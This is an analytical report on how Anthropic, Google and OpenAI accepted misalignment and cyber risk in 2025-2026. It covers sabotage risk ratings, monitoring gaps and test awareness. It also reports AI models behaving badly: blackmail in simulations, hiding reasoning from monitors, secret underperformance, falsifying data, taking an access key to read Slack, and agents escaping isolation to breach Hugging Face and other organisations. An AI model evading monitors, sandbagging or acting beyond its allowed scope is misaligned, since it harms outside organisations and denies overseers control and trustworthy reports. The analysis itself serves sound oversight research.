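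Under version 2.2 of the policy, the two Anthropic officers who accepted the risk of Opus 4 had to share their decision and the Safeguards Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Neither body had to agree, but both would have known about the admitted weaknesses before customers could use the model. Google's framework does not mention a similar duty.

If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and take corrective action. The officer also had to reconsider the argument before Anthropic released a substantially different model or offered a new form of access, such as letting customers retrain a model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, more often than the yearly review. The table of contents of at least one report lists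 a section on the availability and repair of highly effective universal jailbreaks.

Google's framework sets no deadline for reviewing an updated safety case. Neither company's rule requires suspending the model during the review. A novice who needs only a few dozen answers could get them within 30 days.

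## How developers accept misalignment risk

Misalignment risk is the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions even when its users mean well, whereas the decisions on biological safeguards concerned people who might misuse a model. Anthropic has published ratings of its misalignment risk since 2025, and it raised its rating in August 2026 without stopping development.

### Why the evidence is weaker

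A model has little reason to hide what it knows about virology. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 points out that a model disposed to sabotage would have a clearer reason to hide that disposition. Such a model might behave well during any test it could recognise and badly afterwards. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as the company intends.

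Rare behaviour is also hard to find, even when the model isn't hiding it. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Over ten million conversations with customers, it will happen about ten times.

The risk also begins before release, because Anthropic's staff use its models first. The company expects a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from this internal use, when a model can get powerful access early and could affect how Anthropic trains later models. A catastrophe would harm people outside the company who had never been offered the model. Staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its risk assessment.

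### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report in October 2025 on sabotage, which it defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". No decision depended on this rating, because Opus 4 had not reached the threshold at which Anthropic's policy required such a report. Anthropic said the report laid out the existing level of risk.

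The company made three main claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The tests gave some support to each claim. When researchers told Opus 4 to carry out a secret side task, it kept mentioning the task in its written reasoning. In extreme simulated situations it sometimes resorted to blackmail, but it nearly always described its actions openly.

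Anthropic didn't think any one of these claims was enough. Samuel Bowman, who presented the work in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), said current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

METR, an outside research nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's questions exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic. The company's training had put some pressure on the model that probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. This mattered because Anthropic relied partly on reading that reasoning to detect sabotage. The review helped speed up changes to how Anthropic trained later models.

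Anthropic also listed circumstances that would cast doubt on the rating, such as a model that had passed an alignment audit attempting an unexpected and seriously misaligned action. Few of the acceptance decisions described so far have conditions this specific. The conditions also made the rating short-lived. According to Bowman, the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. By the time Anthropic finished, it had to exclude two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It regarded their awareness of being tested as a warning sign.

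### Claude Opus 4.6 and the first Risk Report

Anthropic's policy at the time required a case against misalignment risk once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By late 2025 the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold, so it promised a sabotage report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had reached the threshold. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing the model.

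Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and gave four reasons. Its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals. Its tests had found no such goals. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. The model was also too limited at long-term planning and at reasoning without a visible trace to carry out ambitious sabotage under the existing monitoring.

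The argument from limited ability had weakened since the pilot. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most automated tests of independent research that the tests no longer provided useful evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

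In another test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched its reasoning. The model succeeded 18 per cent of the time. Anthropic concluded that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught, though it didn't regard the test as strong evidence. The conclusion is reasonable for a model that has to act repeatedly, because if attempts were independent, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 1 in 5,000. An 18 per cent success rate is much less reassuring for sabotage that needs to succeed only once.

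Anthropic then examined eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. For each, it graded how much protection came from the model's lack of harmful inclinations and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Source of protection | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's lack of harmful inclinations | 3 routes | 5 routes | None |
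| Monitoring and related safeguards | None | 5 routes | 3 routes |

The rating depended more on a belief about the model than on the safeguards around it. Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use and that it had not tested them end to end.

The pilot had examined a ninth route, leaks of company secrets, which Anthropic considered the least well mitigated. The Opus 4.6 report omits it from the main routes. The omission is defensible because Anthropic had already judged that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other routes would, but it also removed the most likely serious incident from the list.

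METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and a few weeks without a major incident provide little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

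Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeated the rating and extended the analysis to other versions of its models, including one that refused fewer requests. Anthropic described the risks it had examined as low. It justified accepting them by concluding that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as informing the world about AI and making safety practices feasible for others to adopt.

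In the policy that took effect that day, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview separately in April. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the rating as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also wrote that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

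Its main argument was again that the assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. According to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". This conclusion is difficult to support with tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers looking inside the model found signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts that it suspected a test but didn't mention this in its written reasoning. Such suspicion makes good behaviour in those transcripts less informative, though it isn't evidence of bad intentions.

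Redwood Research doesn't think such assessments are critical yet, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, the low rating may well have been correct, but the assessment was weaker evidence for it than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. It also clarified that some of its statements about risk concerned failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

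### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | Assessment | Outcome rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | Catastrophe | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Significantly harmful outcomes" | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
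| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 system card | Harm from misalignment | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Harm from misalignment | "Low" |

None of these words has a published probability range. In the pilot report, Anthropic said it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise estimate. That uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range instead of a single figure, as the US defence standard does for words such as "remote".

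The lack of a scale matters more here because the possible harm is so large. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that likelihood is 2 per cent and successful sabotage would raise it to 3 per cent. If "very low" means a 1-in-1,000 chance of such sabotage, the model adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, that would amount to 80,000 expected deaths. If "very low" means 1 in a million, the figure is 80. The published rating is compatible with both figures, but a reader who considers 80 expected deaths tolerable might well refuse 80,000.

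The ratings are more useful for comparison. They show that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors, and its overall position riskier in August than in February. Even these comparisons are inexact, because the main label stayed the same when the risk rose in April, and Anthropic changed the outcome it was rating from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The company was not slowing development broadly, but it had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding Model 2 prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't remove the risk from Anthropic's own use, where the company expects much of the danger from sabotage to arise.

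Anthropic's February reasoning already allowed it to continue at the higher misalignment rating. It had rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and still found that its work passed the cost-benefit test. A "low" rating for misalignment was therefore no higher than what the company had already accepted. The benefits it cited also apply to almost any model it might develop, since nearly all of them help to keep it at the frontier. Anthropic would need to name a rating at which those benefits were no longer enough, because otherwise it could give the same explanation if the rating rose to "moderate".

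An outside review would have been especially valuable after the rating rose. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one for the August report.

### Google's argument from propensity

Google's Frontier Safety Framework has a capability level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. A model with enough of both could undermine human control.

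Google can accept the risk from a model at this level if it finds that the safeguards are sufficient, as it would for biological risk, or if it judges that the model is capable of undermining control but very unlikely to have the propensity to do so.

The argument from propensity rests on a sensible idea. Banks employ cashiers who could steal, partly because they believe few cashiers want to. If Google had to treat every capable model as hostile, it might impose expensive restrictions on models that posed no danger.

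The weak premise in Google's argument is that the company can know what the model is inclined to do. Most of the evidence comes from watching how the model behaves, but a model that reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level has the abilities that make its behaviour in tests unreliable. Anthropic supported its claim about Opus 4.6's inclinations by arguing that the model wasn't capable of hiding bad ones. Google would find it much harder to make that argument about a model at this level.

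A calculation shows how much this matters. Anthropic reports that its automated audit, working without human help, found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older model. Suppose that a new model has a 5 per cent chance of having a harmful propensity, that an audit would catch 70 per cent of such models, and that harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to

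$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95} \approx 1.6\%$$

If harmful models recognise the audit so often that it catches only 20 per cent of them, a model that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being harmful, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the same clean result.

Google could reply that it doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, check whether its training rewarded harmful goals, and look at the record of similar models. This evidence is better because a model can't manipulate it as easily, but it is still incomplete. Anthropic thought several person-weeks of studying Opus 4.6's internals would probably have revealed harmful goals that were active in many situations, but not goals that appeared only in situations the researchers hadn't studied.

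Evidence about propensity is therefore a good reason for a developer to trust safeguards more when they already look adequate, but it is a poor substitute for them at this level. Much the same criticism applies to Anthropic's ratings, since the company did not rate monitoring as strong protection against any of its eight routes. It has had to rely on limits to its models' abilities to make up for the weakness in monitoring, and those limits are disappearing.

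### The breaches at three organisations

On 30 July 2026, within days of publishing the "very low" rating for Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

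The breaches don't directly contradict the rating. Anthropic had judged a catastrophe very unlikely, and nobody has described these incidents as catastrophic.

These incidents show a gap in what Anthropic was rating. In both February reports, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisation that uses it, but here the models were working for Anthropic and harmed other organisations. None of the eight routes clearly covers a model that attacks other organisations during a test. The closest concerns a model that copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.

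The misconfiguration was a human mistake, so the breaches may not show that the models had harmful goals. But Anthropic can't exclude them for that reason, because its own description of the threat includes innocent mistakes that models make in high-stakes situations.

The incidents also weaken the reasons behind the rating. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had seen it send emails without permission and acquire login credentials too aggressively. The company attributed this to excessive eagerness to complete tasks and thought it unlikely to contribute to any of the eight routes. A model that pursues a hacking exercise into a real company's network could be showing the same eagerness with more skill and wider access. Such a model could do serious damage without a hidden goal, so an audit designed mainly to find hidden goals could miss the danger.

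Anthropic had also argued that it would restrict or withdraw a model after detecting just a handful of clear sabotage attempts. That protection depends on noticing the attempts quickly. The public learned of the April incidents more than two months later. If Anthropic took most of that time to find them, its monitoring was much slower than the argument requires, because the company assumed it would usually have a few days to stop a developing catastrophe.

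Another disclosure in the August report raises similar doubt about whether safeguards operate everywhere they should. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. The February Risk Report, published during that period, listed classifiers among the main protections for these models.

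Anthropic responded to the breaches by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These measures address the immediate cause by stopping the tests from which a model could escape. Anthropic also responded honestly to the evidence by raising the rating to "low", when it could have dismissed that evidence as outside the definition of sabotage. The rating was still "low" when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September.

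A more lasting correction would be to assess harm to outsiders during testing and training as a separate risk, with its own rating and a named person who accepts it before the test begins. The three organisations had no part in deciding to run these evaluations, and a rule that applied only at release would not have protected them.

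## OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's models also attacked an outside organisation during a test in July 2026. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which was even better at hacking, after finding its safeguards sufficient. By the end of that month, it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presented its evidence for the release in a long system card, but its public explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is very short.

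### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, from the target. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

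According to Fortune (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later wrote that, based on tests it ran after the attack, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, the danger came from running the agents internally without those safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

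OpenAI's rules had a similar gap, since they didn't require anyone to accept the risk of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had rated the model High in cybersecurity. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only Critical models also need them during development.

### From the first warning to the release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
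|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| After the attack | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical level and finds Astra's safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | The release of Astra begins |
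| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI proposes safety cases for training; Reuters reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes a safety review before each stage of a model's use |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level by exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing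 one of its own models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI had separately paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons.

The pauses did not clearly satisfy the framework's rule for Critical models, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met the new controls. A defender could argue that the rule required no halt, because OpenAI specified those controls in the same post that announced the danger. The framework does not define its Critical standard precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether the listed controls met it.

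By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence of Astra's abilities. Its experts asked the model to attack a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could run commands on the computer running the browser, using a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although it could have used the lack of such an attack to argue for High.

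OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack program that shows a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, completed 92 per cent.

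OpenAI therefore accepted two different risks. The main danger with the public version is that someone gets past the safeguards, while with Daybreak Blue it is that an attacker passes the vetting or takes over a trusted account. OpenAI's threat model includes both compromised accounts and work outside an approved scope, and the company requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

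### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI wanted to protect against malicious users and against harmful actions Astra might take on its own. Most of OpenAI's published comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol favour Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Runs with an attack on a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Runs in which the model tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
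| Runs in which it tried to get around a second model's veto | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Like the biological jailbreak test, the cyber test makes GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it is, because OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

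The honeypot test imitated the situation before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding system that a model could reach more easily by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in more than half the runs (OpenAI's post of 1 September gives a slightly different figure, 56 per cent). Astra never tried to reach the second flag, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent of runs.

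This is a large improvement on the behaviour that had just caused a real incident, but the evidence comes from only two planted services in one kind of exercise. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. The simulated coding tasks included some similar failures. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

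Astra may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, which had three days to examine a nearly final version, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

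OpenAI added a second layer of protection by monitoring Astra's use of tools in OpenAI's products. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. It runs while the model acts, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from developers, it can send an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation, because nothing in those requests links one to the next. Under ALARP, OpenAI would have to show that the burden of closing this gap was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

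The monitoring takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated a computing overhead of roughly 20 per cent for training and evaluation inside the company. For the released product, it mentions only a "significant compute cost".

### A model that can evade monitoring

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade some monitors when testers told it to. The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, so a model that can control that text can leave out evidence of misbehavior.

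Researchers measured this ability by giving models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of similar medium length, Astra followed the rule in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent. In another experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all the questions GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's.

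Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better at catching sabotage. When researchers instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, such a monitor caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have given the right one. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

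OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The evasion occurred mostly when researchers asked for it, and Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task that needs long thought should still leave a trace.

In effect, OpenAI let better alignment make up for weaker monitoring. This is the most doubtful step in its argument, because the evidence of better alignment comes from tests, and Astra is better at concealment and its output is more likely to mention that it is in a test. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not give the limit in the system card.

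### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside Astra. In some runs, Astra attacked the supply chain by trying to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project that other software depended on. It sometimes created fake identities and made legitimate contributions first to win the developers' trust.

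The Next Web reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

Those percentages don't measure the released product, because customers use Astra with the classifiers on and the institute chose circumstances likely to provoke an attack. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In the results the institute supplied for the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions.

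Yet the result matters for OpenAI's decision because the company calls alignment its main protection against harmful actions by the model itself, and switching off the classifiers tests that protection directly. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, though it did better on the honeypot test. Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation is only partly reassuring, since the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before going out of bounds. OpenAI's claim that Astra is the better aligned model is therefore true for most of the tests in the system card but not for every situation.

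### How OpenAI judged the other 8.5 per cent

OpenAI's leadership made the determination on Astra's cyber safeguards after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, as it had for the biological safeguards. The system card names no individual.

It also contains no separate judgment on the 8.5 per cent of cyber jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse. OpenAI treats refusals as one layer of its safeguards and judges the layers together. When it reran previously reported cyber jailbreaks against the whole system, none produced an attack that counted as a success on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed. The search for new methods found further jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI was still testing the protections it had added against them.

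Judging the layers together is reasonable, because an attacker has to get through all of them. Estimating residual risk therefore requires knowing how often a new attack gets past every layer and yields a working exploit, but the card doesn't include that rate. One measured part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which suggests considerable effort, but OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks that part found.

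The biological argument for tolerating an occasional failure also works less well for exploits. A novice making a pathogen would probably need help for weeks, so a ban after a few days could stop the project. But an attacker who already has a working exploit can keep using it after the account is closed, until the software's makers fix the flaw. One of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios is an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, and a single successful session might be enough to complete such an exploit.

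### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's "safety standards".

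Neither explanation identifies a test or a pass mark. The honeypot, warning and veto tests that OpenAI ran on Astra all measure whether a model stays within its scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed some of them, but this is a guess. The Preparedness Framework doesn't set a pass mark for such tests either. Outsiders therefore could not have used the published rules to apply the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

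GPT-6.1 Astra is difficult to compare with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not published how often it tried to get around warnings. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 per cent of runs, and OpenAI released it. If GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 25 per cent, the acceptable level would lie somewhere between the two, which would give future models a rough standard. If it did so in 15 per cent, OpenAI must have become stricter or found a different fault. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a developer that withholds a model has no routine occasion to publish the results behind that decision.

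Withholding a model also protects only against risks from customers' use. A model that acts outside its scope could still do so while OpenAI's staff test or work with it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Accepting risk during training

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured domain name system, the service that translates web addresses, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

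OpenAI had already set a rule for such alerts in August. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. For the most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so most of the delay comes from detection and human judgment.

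In July, an alert within an hour would have given staff time to respond before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed that incident with the new monitoring, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI built the system after studying that attack. The September breach is better evidence because it was new and the system still caught it quickly, although the monitoring did not prevent the escape.

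In its proposal of 28 September, OpenAI asks for written safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. For a model below the Critical level, someone would then have to judge the risk of training and testing it before the danger arises, as well as the risk of releasing it. The Hugging Face attack showed that this earlier judgment was missing.

In November, OpenAI described stage-by-stage safety reviews that extend the same idea to internal use and release. During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. It therefore depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, alignment has to provide more of the protection. This order is sensible, but at each review OpenAI must again judge whether the protections are "sufficient".

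These practices have developed faster than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI planned to rewrite the framework, but the new version had not appeared among its safety posts by 9 November. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* listed monitoring throughout development and earlier alignment and security safeguards among the changes under way. OpenAI therefore accepted Astra's risk under a framework it had described two weeks earlier as too narrow for the models it was building.

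### Whether one standard explains both outcomes

OpenAI can give a consistent account of the two decisions. It accepted GPT-6 Astra's weaker monitoring because the model seemed more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. If GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its scope, that reason did not apply, and the same standard would rule out its release. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also good evidence that "sufficiently minimize" can constrain the company. OpenAI gave up a planned product, after already reporting that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research.

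Critics can answer that the standard is loose enough to fit almost any pair of decisions. AI Lab Watch objected that the 2025 framework didn't specify a required level of assurance, and the Astra card doesn't specify one either. The two decisions are also consistent with OpenAI having quietly raised its standard after the escape of 20 September, or with its having less to lose by delaying, since customers already had Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra was only an update. These explanations could both be true, and a company that tightens its rules after an incident is behaving well. But without a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it will hold the next model to the September rules or to easier ones.

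The critics have the better argument about the standard, but they have no evidence that either decision was wrong. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the score it required and GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the scope tests it has already reported for GPT-6 Astra. Attackers would learn little from the share of runs in which an unreleased model ignored a warning. In September OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and other developers could hardly adopt a stopping rule without knowing what result triggers it.
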